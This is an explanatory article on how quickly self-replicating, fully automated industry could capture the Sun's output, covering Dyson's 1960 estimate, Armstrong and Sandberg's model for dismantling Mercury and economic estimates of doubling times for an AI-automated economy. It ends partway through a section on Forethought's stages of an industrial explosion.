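# How fast self-replicating industry could capture the solar system's energy

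## What does it mean to capture the Sun's energy, and how many doublings away is it?

A Dyson swarm is a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and together catch much of its light. Nobody has built anything close to one. The idea matters because the Sun is by far the largest source of power near us, and an industry of machines that mine, refine, build and copy themselves without human labour could in principle keep growing until it used most of that power. Published estimates of how long this would take range from a few years to several thousand. Most of the spread comes from a few inputs, above all the industry's doubling time.

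The Sun radiates about 3.828 × 10^26 watts (W), the nominal value adopted by the International Astronomical Union (IAU, 2015). The IAU also gives the sunlight at Earth's distance as 1,361 W per square metre facing the Sun. Earth presents a disc of about 1.28 × 10^14 square metres, so it receives about 1.7 × 10^17 W. That is roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and the rest passes into space.

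The Sun's output is about 19 trillion times the roughly 2 × 10^13 W that human industry runs on. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts world energy supply in 2025 at more than 600 exajoules (6 × 10^20 joules), which is 1.9 × 10^13 W when divided by the 3.16 × 10^7 seconds in a year. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) reports the International Energy Agency's figure for the same year as 655 exajoules, or 2.1 × 10^13 W.

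### The Kardashev scale

In 1964 the Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilisations by how much power they use, because he wanted to know which of them could send a radio signal strong enough for us to detect. *What Kardashev Really Said* (Nielsen, 2014) returns to his original wording. Type I uses about 4 × 10^12 W, which was close to Earth's own consumption when he wrote. Type II harnesses the output of its star, about 4 × 10^26 W, and type III has the power of a galaxy, about 4 × 10^37 W. By that definition, humanity passed type I decades ago. The common claim that we have not yet reached it comes from later writers who changed the definition, such as the physicist Michio Kaku, who reserves type I for a civilisation that uses all the sunlight striking its planet.

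The astronomer Carl Sagan wanted finer steps, and proposed decimals: type 1.0 at 10^16 W, type 1.1 at 10^17 W, and so on. Later writers condensed his series into a formula, with P as the power in watts:

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

For present human use, log10 of 2 × 10^13 is 13.30, so K is about 0.73. For the Sun's whole output, the logarithm is 26.58 and K is about 2.06. A swarm that delivered only a quarter of that output would still reach about 2.0, so type II does not require capturing all of it. Each whole unit of K is a factor of ten billion in power, so the rise from 0.73 to 2.06 represents far more than a tripling of power.

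### Why a swarm and not a shell

The physicist Freeman Dyson, who brought the idea of a Dyson sphere into science in 1960, pictured a "loose collection or swarm of objects", each on its own orbit around a star. Film and fiction usually show a solid ball with a star inside it. The astronomer Jason Wright (2020) recounts that Dyson, answering readers' letters in 1960, called a solid shell or ring "mechanically impossible". In an interview for Web of Stories, an online collection of filmed recollections, Dyson traced the confusion to his own phrase "artificial biosphere", which science fiction writers had taken to mean a rigid structure.

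Wright also explains why the shell fails. Inside a uniform hollow sphere the gravitational pulls cancel, so the shell and the star exert no net force on each other, and nothing holds the star at the centre. Any small disturbance, such as the tug of a distant planet, would set the shell drifting until it struck the star, unless engines constantly corrected its position.

Buckling is a worse problem. A planet stays in orbit because it moves sideways fast enough to keep missing the Sun. A closed shell cannot do this over its whole surface, because its poles stay still even if it spins, so its stiffness alone must keep it from buckling under the Sun's gravity. Wright calculates that a shell ten metres thick with the density of water would need a stiffness of about 10^13 gigapascals. Carbyne, a chain of carbon atoms and the strongest material known, falls short by nine orders of magnitude. The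 required stiffness does not depend on the shell's radius, so a smaller shell would be no better.

Separate collectors avoid both troubles. Each one is in free fall around the Sun, like a planet, so the Sun's gravity only bends its path. Collectors can't be too light, though, because sunlight pushes on them. According to Wright, this push exceeds the Sun's gravity if a collector has a mass of less than about 0.8 grams per square metre. A swarm can also start small, because the first collectors can supply power for making more as soon as they are in place.

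### Forty-four doublings

A self-replicating system builds complete copies of itself from surrounding material, as living things do. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes an acorn as essentially a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making more acorns. An industrial version would be a set of mines, refineries, workshops and power plants that could together build a second set. The time this takes is called the replication time.

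If every factory, old and new, keeps copying itself, one becomes two, two become four, and after n rounds there are 2^n. This is exponential growth, and the time each round takes is the doubling time. An industry would double more slowly than a single factory could copy itself, because part of its output has to go into collectors, transport and repairs. Present-day industry also grows roughly exponentially, but it needs workers, and the supply of workers grows slowly. Machines that did all the work would remove that limit on growth, though others would remain.

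The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 W, which is 1.9 × 10^13 times the 2 × 10^13 W that humans use. Since 2^44 is about 1.8 × 10^13, human power use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's output. The first 13 doublings would bring it to the level of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and the remaining 31 would have to draw on light that now misses the planet.

How long this takes depends on the doubling time. The Energy Institute reports growth of 1.7% in 2025 and a six-fold rise over the past 75 years, which averages about 2.4% a year. The table compares those two rates with a slower one and two far faster ones.

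| Growth of the power supply | Doubling time | Time to reach the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 70 years | about 3,070 years |
| 1.7% a year (world growth in 2025) | 41 years | about 1,810 years |
| 2.4% a year (average of the past 75 years) | 29 years | about 1,280 years |
| One doubling a year | 1 year | 44 years |
| One doubling a month | 1 month | 3.7 years |

The starting and finishing points matter surprisingly little. Two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat, according to the think tank Ember in the same review, so counting only the useful third as the start would add 1.6 doublings. If the swarm had to deliver only a tenth of the Sun's output, it would need 3.3 fewer doublings. Even a project that began in space with a single megawatt, and got no further help from Earth, would need 68 doublings instead of 44, which would add two years at one doubling a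 month.

If the doubling time is constant, however, the total time is directly proportional to it. There is no reason it should stay constant over a 19-trillion-fold expansion, during which the industry would have to leave Earth, change its raw materials and find new ways to shed heat. The total is the sum of 44 doubling times, and one slow doubling can take longer than all the others combined. If 43 doublings took a month each and a bottleneck stretched the remaining one to fifty years, the whole expansion would take nearly 54 years.

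### Dyson's estimate of 1960

Freeman Dyson gave the first quantitative version of the argument in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, a one-page report in *Science* in June 1960 about how to find alien civilisations. He reasoned that a civilisation living on its star's light would have to give off the same energy as heat, so it would glow in the infrared, at wavelengths around 10 micrometres. (Dyson credited the general picture to Olaf Stapledon's 1937 novel *Star Maker*.) Astronomers later looked for this glow. Carrigan (2008), in *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*, searched data from an infrared satellite that had scanned 96% of the sky and found a handful of ambiguous candidates.

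Dyson used our solar system as a model to persuade readers that such an object was not absurd. He put the human energy supply at 10^13 W, a generous estimate, and the Sun's output at 4 × 10^26 W. He wrote that population and industry, growing at an average of 1% a year, would expand by a factor of 10^12 in about 3,000 years. His power figures actually imply a factor of 4 × 10^13, which would take about 3,150 years at that rate. Four years later, Kardashev assumed the same rate and arrived at 3,200 years.

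Dyson chose Jupiter, which has a mass of 2 × 10^27 kilograms, as the material. Spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, it would supply about two tonnes per square metre, forming a layer two to three metres thick. He wanted that much because he was picturing a place to live, with machinery for using sunlight built in. He estimated that taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would require about 10^37 joules, which the Sun radiates in 2.6 × 10^10 seconds, or roughly 800 years.

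Modern estimates keep most of this reasoning but change two inputs, the first of which is the growth rate. Dyson's 1% applied to a whole society, including its people, and he expected population pressure to drive it. An industry made up only of machines isn't limited by population growth, and with a doubling time of a year or less, Dyson's three millennia shrink to decades or years.

The choice of planet also matters more when growth is fast. Dismantling Jupiter would take as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. That delay is large but tolerable in a 3,000-year expansion and prohibitive in a 44-year one, because even an industry that already captured the Sun's entire output would need centuries to finish, however fast it had grown.

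Dismantling Mercury would take far less energy than dismantling Jupiter. The energy needed to pull a planet apart against its own gravity is roughly 3GM²/5R, where G is the gravitational constant, M the planet's mass and R its radius. For Jupiter this is about 2 × 10^36 joules, or 170 years of the Sun's output (Dyson's larger figure also covers rearranging the material). For Mercury it is about 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun radiates in under an hour and a half. But Mercury would make a much thinner swarm. Spread over a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun, its mass would be a little over one kilogram per square metre, which is too thin to live on but may be ample for mirrors or panels. The choice of planet therefore depends largely on what the swarm is for. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted power rather than living space, so they chose Mercury, and they estimated that the project would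 take 31 years.

### What exploratory engineering can establish

Calculations like these are exploratory engineering, which Armstrong and Sandberg describe as working out which techniques are compatible with known physics and could plausibly come within human reach. They concede that showing a machine breaks no physical law is the easy part, and that "estimating when, how and if" anyone could build it is far more subtle.

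The paper adds two assumptions to get from what is possible to what is plausible. The first is that people can eventually reproduce, under their own control, anything that happens in nature, including self-replication and intelligence. The second is that any task that can be done can be automated, including building new factories. If both hold, the size of the project is no longer a fundamental obstacle, because equipment can build more equipment given energy and time. The argument depends mostly on these assumptions. An acorn shows that matter can copy itself, but it does so in soil, water and air, and it makes wood. It is weaker evidence that a factory on an airless planet could make all its own bearings, motors and computer chips, let alone quickly.

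Armstrong and Sandberg also argue that their plan is robust because most of its steps have alternatives if one technique fails. This is a fair defence of the claim that the project is possible, but a weaker defence of any claim about speed, because a substitute technique may work and still take ten times as long.

Physical limits are a more secure basis for conclusions than designs. A design shows at most that one method is possible, and if it turns out to be flawed, another may still work. But every scheme for dismantling Jupiter must supply the energy that binds the planet together, whatever machines it uses.

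The method doesn't establish whether anyone would want to do this or when it might happen. Armstrong and Sandberg set motives aside for their calculation, and Dyson wrote of our own solar system, "I do not argue that this is what will happen". Armstrong and Sandberg expect self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence to become available at some point in the next few millennia, but they don't date the start of their 31 years. Forecasting the year in which a swarm might exist would require separate evidence about how soon machines could take over the work.

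## How did Armstrong and Sandberg arrive at 31 years for taking Mercury apart?

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted Mercury's material for a swarm of solar collectors powerful enough to launch probes to other galaxies. Power from the first collectors would be used to lift material for more collectors, whose power would lift still more. They calculated that this would take Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years. The last material removed would still need five years of processing, so the swarm would be finished about 36 years after the start.

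The calculation fills a few pages of the preprint that Armstrong and Sandberg submitted to *Acta Astronautica* in March 2013, but it seems to be missing from the published article. A reader who compared the two versions reported that the journal text condenses the whole section on launching probes, including the dismantling of Mercury, into one paragraph. Sandberg still repeats the 31-year figure in a later blog post, *Likely not even a microDyson*, and adds that he and Armstrong "did not try to push things".

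### Bradbury's eleven days

The preprint credits the scheme to an unpublished analysis by Robert Bradbury, who was designing computers that would run on a star's entire output. Parts of his reasoning survive in mailing-list posts from 1999. Leitl (1999), in *SPACE*, quotes his main result, that dismantling Mercury and harvesting all of the Sun's power would take about 11 days, using panels of about one kilogram per square metre. With that power, Bradbury expected that dismantling everything else except Saturn and Jupiter would take about 12 years.

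When Eugene Leitl asked how Mercury could be taken apart so fast, Bradbury (1999), in *SPACE*, described an exponentially growing array of collectors that would beam power down to mass drivers (electromagnetic tracks that throw material into space without rockets) all over the planet. He conceded that 11 days would require machines that double their mass as quickly as nanotechnology might allow. He added that speed is also limited by how thin the collectors can be and how long it takes to move them into position on the far side of the Sun. Two days later, Bradbury (1999), in *Planetary Dismantlement*, explained that he chose these two factors because they had the greatest effect in his simulations.

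The second limit makes 11 days hard to accept as the time to complete a swarm. The far side of Mercury's orbit is about 116 million kilometres away in a straight line, so a collector would have to average more than 120 kilometres per second to get there in time. Mercury orbits at about 48 kilometres per second. The figure makes more sense as an estimate of how long dismantling the planet would take if energy were the only limit. A year later, Bradbury (2000) gave tens of years for dismantling the planets of a system like ours in *Terraforming NOT!*.

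Armstrong and Sandberg kept Bradbury's feedback loop and both of his key inputs, but chose values that make the process far slower. Their collectors are about four times heavier than his, and each takes five years to make and put in place.

### The inputs

The model rests on five assumptions:

1. The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as usable power at Mercury, after losses in concentrating, converting and beaming it.
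2. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
3. A tenth of the available energy goes into throwing material off the planet. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and reprocessing, or is lost.
4. Turning the material into collectors and placing them in the right orbits takes five years. This is the processing delay.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

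The weight of a collector follows from the last assumption. Half of Mercury's mass is about 1.65 × 10^23 kilograms, and a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance has an area of 4.21 × 10^22 square metres. Dividing the mass by the area gives 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The blogger thequantummilkman points out in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that this calculation starts from the available mass. It therefore gives the most the collectors could weigh, rather than the weight they need. The preprint describes the likely mirrors as film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held by a network of struts. An iron film that thin would weigh about 8 grams per square metre, roughly 500 times less than the 3.92 kilograms available.

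Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules (MJ), the kinetic energy of a kilogram moving at the escape velocity of 4.25 kilometres per second. At that rate, lifting the whole planet would take 3.0 × 10^30 joules. The energy actually needed is the binding energy of 1.8 × 10^30 joules, because gravity weakens as the planet shrinks, making later loads easier to lift. Assuming nine megajoules for every kilogram is therefore somewhat pessimistic.

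The third assumption leaves nine times as much energy, or 81 MJ per kilogram, for mining, refining and manufacture. According to the preprint, chemical bonds hold less than one megajoule per mole. For iron, at 56 grams per mole, that is less than 18 MJ per kilogram, so 81 MJ would be enough to break every bond in a kilogram of the metal several times over.

### From payback time to doubling time

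These inputs determine how long a collector takes to replace the energy that went into it. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square metre. A third of that is usable, and a tenth of the usable part goes to the launchers, which gives them 300 watts. A new square metre of collector needs 3.92 kilograms of usable material. Half of what leaves the planet is waste, so the launchers must lift 7.84 kilograms, which takes 71 MJ. Supplying that energy at 300 watts takes about 2.7 days.

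A collector thus takes 2.7 days to capture the energy needed to build another of its own size, so it can supply the energy for about 135 a year. If new collectors arrived without delay, the swarm would double every 1.9 days, but in the model each one takes five years to arrive.

For the first five years, only the original square kilometre of panels powers the lifting, at about 33 kilograms a second. This yields enough material for about 670 square kilometres of collectors, which arrive steadily between year 5 and year 10. As they arrive, they power more lifting, so the collector area reaches about 230,000 square kilometres by year 15 and 52 million by year 20. The preprint's graph of available power also climbs in five-year steps, which gradually smooth out into a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

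The preprint prints no equation for the loop, but its assumptions lead to a simple one. Let A(t) be the area of working collectors t years after the start, τ the processing delay, and k the number of successors that a collector can pay for in a year. Then:

dA/dt = k A(t − τ)

The collector area that comes into use today is proportional to the area that was working τ years ago, because those older collectors lifted the material for the new ones.

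After the first few cycles, the area grows at a steady exponential rate λ, so that A is proportional to e^(λt). Substituting this into the equation gives λ = k e^(−λτ), which rearranges to λτ e^(λτ) = kτ. The solution uses a standard function called the Lambert function. W(x) is the number w for which w e^w = x. It follows that:

λ = W(kτ) / τ

With k at 135 per year and τ at five years, kτ is about 670 and W(kτ) is 4.92. Dividing by τ gives a growth rate of 0.98 per year, so the swarm doubles about every eight and a half months.

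The swarm doubles about seven times in each five-year cycle, becoming nearly 140 times larger. Some online discussions of the paper treat the five years as the doubling time, an understandable mistake, since popular accounts such as the video script by Rational Animations describe the power as growing in five-year cycles. Growing from one square kilometre to a complete swarm takes 55 doublings, compared with the 44 that separate present human power use from the Sun's output, because the starting array is so small. If each of the 55 took five years, the project would last 276 years.

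### A rerun takes longer than 31 years

Running the delay equation from the first square kilometre with the stated inputs gives about 35.7 years for the last material to leave Mercury and about 40.7 years for the swarm to be completed. Both are roughly four and a half years later than the preprint implies. The rerun does match the preprint's pattern of growth, with 98% of Mercury's mass leaving in the last four years.

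A different reading of the fifth assumption removes most of the gap. If the launchers lift only the usable half of the planet and leave the waste on the ground, the payback time falls to 1.4 days and the last load leaves after about 31.5 years, within about three months of the published result. This reading is hard to reconcile with the statement that Mercury is "completely disassembled", since half of it would remain. Allowing for the planet's weakening gravity saves only about half a year, so it cannot explain the gap by itself.

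In a blog post, *What is the natural timescale for making a Dyson shell?*, Sandberg (2016) gives a figure of about 40 years for a shell made from Mercury, without explaining the change from 31. The difference matters little for the argument, because plausible changes to the inputs change the answer by much more.

### Why the delay matters more than the mass

The table shows what happens when one input changes and the others keep their original values. The third column is a quick estimate that assumes steady growth at rate λ. A complete swarm is 4.2 × 10^16 times larger than the first array, and the natural logarithm of that number is 38.3, so the time is 38.3/λ. The last column comes from solving the whole equation, including the slow start.

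| Case | Doubling time | Estimate from the steady rate | Full run, until the swarm is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of 5 years (original inputs) | 8.5 months | 39 years | 41 years |
| Delay of 1 year | 10 weeks | 10.6 years | 11 years |
| Delay of 6 months | 6 weeks | 6.2 years | 6.4 years |
| Delay of 1 month | 12 days | 1.8 years | 1.8 years |
| No delay | 1.9 days | 104 days | 104 days |
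| Delay of 5 years, collectors 500 times lighter | 4 months | 18 years | 20 years |

Halving the delay to two and a half years would shorten the full run from 41 years to 23, but halving the weight of the collectors would shorten it only to 36.5. Making the collectors 500 times lighter would save about as much time as halving the delay.

This is because five years is already hundreds of payback periods. In that time, a collector gathers enough energy to lift the material for about 670 others, but each of those takes five years to start contributing. If collectors are lighter, one can lift the material for more than 300,000 others. The project then needs about four cycles instead of eight, but each cycle still lasts five years. In the formula, k appears only inside W, which grows roughly like a logarithm, whereas τ also divides the whole expression.

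The importance of Bradbury's two limits depends on how long collectors take to make and position. If the delay is only days, their thinness has a large effect, because the time is then nearly proportional to the payback period. If the delay is years, thinness has much less effect.

The same logic applies to efficiency. Armstrong and Sandberg write that disassembly time scales linearly with the available energy, and they offer this as a sign that the result is robust. With the delay in place, the result is even more robust, because halving the collectors' efficiency would add about five years to the full run, whereas linear scaling would add forty.

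Sandberg's 2016 post models the same feedback loop using material from Earth, with no processing delay. It assumes that each square metre of the shell has a mass of one kilogram and provides 300 watts, and that lifting and melting the material takes about 40 MJ per kilogram. Under these assumptions, the shell takes 78 days to build. Sandberg attributes the much longer time in the preprint to its "pretty slow transport system", which corresponds to the processing delay.

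Considering only transport, and not whether factories could work that fast, a delay between a few months and a year looks defensible. The swarm would then be finished roughly 4 to 11 years after the start. The post suggests about a year as the natural time for moving something across the distance between Earth and the Sun, and Mercury's orbit is smaller than that. The preprint compares its five years with Mercury's orbital period of 88 days. A delay of one month would be too short for collectors to spread around the whole orbit, so they would have to start working while still close to Mercury. This seems possible early on, when there are too few of them to block each other's light, but it gets harder towards the end.

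The size of the first array has only a modest effect. Starting with a hectare of panels instead of a square kilometre would add about five years. Starting much larger would help more, and thequantummilkman noticed that the plan ignores the sunlight falling on Mercury itself. The planet's sunlit face receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts (the blog gives 6.5 × 10^15, which doesn't follow from its own inputs). In the rerun, the swarm takes more than 18 years to catch that much light. If machines covered the planet's surface with panels before launching anything, the swarm would be complete about 23 years after the first launch. That would save 17 years, minus the time it took to cover the surface.

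### The energy floor

A complete swarm that wasted no energy could supply Mercury's binding energy in about 80 minutes. With the losses in the model, it would take 2.7 days to lift the planet, because only a thirtieth of the sunlight reaches the launchers and each kilogram requires the full nine megajoules. The published 31 years is about 200,000 times the 80-minute minimum, so a shortage of sunlight cannot explain why the project is slow.

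A swarm of thin collectors would need only a small part of Mercury. thequantummilkman shows that removing a small fraction of a uniform planet's mass takes about five-thirds of that fraction of the planet's binding energy. Collectors made of film weighing 8 grams per square metre would use one five-hundredth of Mercury, even if half of the lifted material were wasted. Lifting that much would take a third of one percent of the binding energy, which is the Sun's total output over 16 seconds.

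World of Weird Things' *why we won't build a dyson sphere soon* (2012) describes a very different early estimate, by a Forbes blogger and the astronomer Phil Plait, that a perfectly efficient swarm would need 174 years to repay the energy spent dismantling Mercury. Repaying Mercury's binding energy over 174 years takes about 3 × 10^20 watts, less than a millionth of the Sun's output. The figure could therefore be right for a very small set of collectors, but not for a swarm that surrounds the Sun.

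### What the model leaves out

The equation tracks only the collectors. It leaves out the energy and time needed to build mines, refineries, factories and launchers, as if these were available whenever there was enough power. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a major government could already set up a small mine on Mercury and a factory in orbit to process the material it sends up, and that their plan is a fully automated version of this. That is a reasonable argument that each step is possible on a small scale, but the difficulty is how large the machinery would have to become.

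In the rerun, when half of Mercury remains, about eight months before the end, the launchers would be throwing off 5.5 × 10^15 kilograms every second, or nearly 120 kilograms per second from each square metre of the remaining surface. The ground would sink by almost 80 metres an hour, and the mines and mass drivers would have to keep working as it fell.

The factories in space would face a similar load. Because growth is so fast compared with the delay, less than 1% of the swarm would be working when the last material left the planet. The rest would be between the launchers and its final orbit, so the processing plants and transport fleet would have to hold nearly all the usable material at once. Sandberg acknowledges part of this problem in the 2016 post when he notes that each converting machine can handle only a limited flow of mass, but the equation doesn't include that limit.

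Armstrong and Sandberg list several simplifications. Mercury's surface contains less iron than its core, so more of the early material would go to waste, and the first collectors might need a different design. The core is hot and would need cooling, though its heat might also supply power. Placing collectors would become harder as the orbits filled up. This barely affects the 31 years, since so little of the swarm is in place before the planet is gone, but it could lengthen the period after that. The model also puts no limit on waste heat, which critics such as thequantummilkman regard as its most serious flaw.

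Leaving out the machines matters because they have to grow as fast as the collectors do. With the original inputs, the mines, factories and launchers must double in number or capacity about every eight and a half months for decades. If the mining and launching equipment could double only once a year, removing the whole planet would take about 48 years, starting from 33 kilograms a second. Lighter or more efficient collectors would not shorten that time. If the equipment doubled every five years, removing the planet would take more than two centuries.

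## How fast could industry on Earth double if machines did all the work?

Nobody has built a factory that copies itself, so we can't measure how fast the machinery on Mercury would double. The best evidence for heavy industry comes from the economy on Earth, where government statisticians record what each industry needs from the others. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses those records to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Damon Binder, a physicist by training and a senior researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. "Industrial explosion" is the research group Forethought's name for rapidly accelerating growth of physical production once machines replace human labour.

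The supply of workers limits growth today because factories can make machines but not workers. A country that doubled its factories overnight would have nobody to run the new ones. Binder says this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. If robots could do the work, factories could make their own workforce. A robot that cost $30,000 and did $30 worth of work an hour, day and night, would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. New factories would no longer stand idle for lack of staff, so far more output could go into building them.

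Some tasks may resist automation. Binder replies that people freed from other tasks could do those, so if humans still had to handle one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That is a good answer for the first few years, but 20-fold growth is only 4.3 doublings. Even if only one task in a million still needed a person, growth would stall after about 20 doublings, less than half the number needed to reach the Sun's output.

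### How to calculate the fastest possible growth

Input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, list what each industry buys to make its products. The entry for aluminium, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining that smelters buy. The latest detailed US tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the buildings and machines that each industry holds. The entries are in dollars, but the tables are detailed enough that the dollar amounts track physical quantities, such as tonnes of steel, fairly closely.

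The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest growth rate that an economy can sustain if it reinvests everything it makes. An invented economy with two industries shows the idea. One industry makes machines, the other makes materials, and robots do all the work. Suppose that:

- making $1 of machines a year uses up $0.50 of materials and requires a stock of machines worth $0.50
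- making $1 of materials a year requires a stock of machines worth $1.50
- a tenth of all machines wear out each year

If the machine makers produce $100 of machines a year, they need $50 of materials. Together, the two industries need a stock of machines worth $50 + $75 = $125. Of the $100 of new machines, $12.50 replace worn-out ones and $87.50 enlarge the stock, so the stock grows at a rate of 87.50/125 = 0.70 per year. For steady growth, the doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate, so this economy doubles in almost exactly a year.

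If people took half of the new machines for their own use, only $37.50 would be left for growth. The growth rate would fall to 0.30 per year and the doubling time would rise to 2.3 years. The doubling time would more than double because the machines would still wear out just as fast.

In a real economy, almost every product is an input to something else, so all the industries' accounts have to balance at once:

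(I − A − D) x = g B x

The list x gives the output of each industry. For each dollar of output, A gives the inputs that the industries use up, D gives the equipment they must replace, and B gives the equipment they must hold. I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The left side is therefore what remains of each product after industries use up inputs and replace equipment, and the right side is what they need to grow at rate g. Solving the equation gives the highest possible g and the one mix of industries that can sustain it. In the example, the mix is two dollars of machines for every dollar of materials.

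### What the US tables give

Binder sets out the full calculation in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). It covers 398 of the industries and adds two more to supply robots and computing. The answer depends partly on how many hours a week the machines run. At today's hours, the automated economy would double every 1.2 years. If every plant ran every hour of the week, it would double in under seven months. The table assumes that plants run day and night, as in wartime, but stop for maintenance. Only its last two rows include construction delays, and only the last row allows for consumption.

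| Case | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing at their expected cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Robots and computing ten times more expensive | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Expected cost, with all power from solar panels and four-hour batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Expected cost, with more expensive mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months |
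| The same, with construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, with people consuming nearly half of the surplus | 0.32 | 26 months |

In Binder's own series, the growth rate drops by about two-fifths if robots and computing both cost ten times more. His essay plays down this effect, saying that even a tenfold increase in the cost of machine labour would not slow growth much. The economy would still double every year and a half, so this does not overturn his main result.

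Construction delays matter far less here than the five-year processing delay did on Mercury. An automated economy on Earth would need about 15 months to make goods worth as much as its own equipment, and a delay of a few months adds little to that. With k at 0.79 per year and τ at three months, the equation from the Mercury model, λ = W(kτ)/τ, gives a growth rate of 0.67 per year, almost the same as the 0.66 in Binder's full calculation.

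Solar power slows growth more, because supplying the same amount of energy with panels and batteries takes more equipment. At today's costs, Binder puts the doubling time of an economy powered by solar, batteries and nuclear closer to two years than one. The 18 months in the table is based on the costs he expects in 2030 and only four hours of battery storage. When a reader objected that four hours would not make solar power reliable, Binder agreed, so 18 months is probably too short for an economy that relied on solar panels alone.

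Consumption slows growth as well. An economy that reinvested only half its surplus would double about every 20 months, according to Binder, who expects most countries and companies to reinvest more to keep up with rivals. These slowdowns compound, so an economy that ran on solar power and reinvested only half its surplus would grow at a rate of about 0.23 per year and double every three years, even without construction delays.

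Depletion of raw materials would have little effect at first, since mining is only about 1% of output. Binder estimates that poorer ores would reduce the growth rate by about 0.02 over the first several doublings. Oil is the exception, because building the equipment for an economy four times larger would use up most of the remaining reserves. This is one reason to consider solar power.

The next problem would be copper. Binder calculates that an economy ten times larger would have to mine ore containing about 0.15% copper. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times more energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, so this need not stop growth. But Binder's estimates for minerals stop at tenfold growth, or 3.3 doublings, and human power use would have to double 13 times to match the sunlight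 reaching Earth.

### The first doubling would take about four years

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for such fast growth. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery would rise from 1.1% of US output to 17%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the shift to that mix on the condition that nobody's living standards fall.

At present working hours, the output of electricity and other utilities would take 4.3 years to double and 1.9 years to double again. Machinery output would double within months because there is so little of it now. Utilities would grow more slowly because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of equipment for each unit of output. Running everything day and night would cut their first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays would raise it to about four. If people also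 consumed 70% of output and construction took a year, the first doubling would take nearly seven years.

One reader of the series argued that advanced computer chips would slow the expansion, because chip factories are complex and take years to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that the industry could make up for long construction times by building more factories at once. But he conceded that he had not studied the question in detail and that a chip bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector of his model.

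Robot production currently grows much more slowly. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, that it doubles about every three years on average. Output of humanoid robots doubles every six months, but manufacturers made only about 16,000 in 2025, and most buyers wanted them for research or publicity. Output of robotic arms, at 570,000 a year, doubles every eight years.

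If demand suddenly became almost unlimited, the first limit on robot production would be factory construction. Denain and Rivière think a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The next limit would be precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and the world currently makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027.

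That forecast is compatible with Binder's because it covers factories that people build and run. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build other robots, although they expect this to speed up production after the first few waves. They also collected wartime examples of rapid growth in a single product, such as US tank production, which grew more than fourfold in a year during the Second World War. But tank factories could take workers, steel and electricity from the rest of the economy. If the whole economy doubled, it would have to produce all of these itself, so the wartime record is weak evidence for Binder's yearly doubling.

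Slow adoption would delay the expansion but have little effect on its eventual speed. In a simplified version of Binder's model, total output doubles after about five years if investors put 13% of national output into automated industry each year, and after about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. The difference is only about seven years because the automated factories soon provide most of their own growth.

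Regulation is harder to dismiss as a limit on growth. Binder argues that a ban would not last long, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and a country that allowed it would be vastly richer within a few years. This political argument is plausible, but the input-output tables provide no evidence for it. Governments that controlled the supply of chips or robots might be able to slow automation in other countries as well as their own.

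Vasco Grilo (2026) raises a more general doubt in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a forum post that shares Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder. Grilo comments that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". This seems right, because the calculation assumes that machines can do every job and that their owners want to build more of them, and it cannot show that either will happen. Binder accepts part of this. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be correct.

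### Would doubling times get shorter?

The estimates so far assume that production methods stay the same. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider what happens if those methods improve. They divide the expansion into three stages: AI directs human workers, then robot factories replace those workers, and finally nanotechnology builds things with atomic-scale machines.

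In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them from moment to moment. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make each worker about twice as productive, that better management would triple firms' output, and that office workers moving to manual jobs would double output again. Together these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round down to ten.

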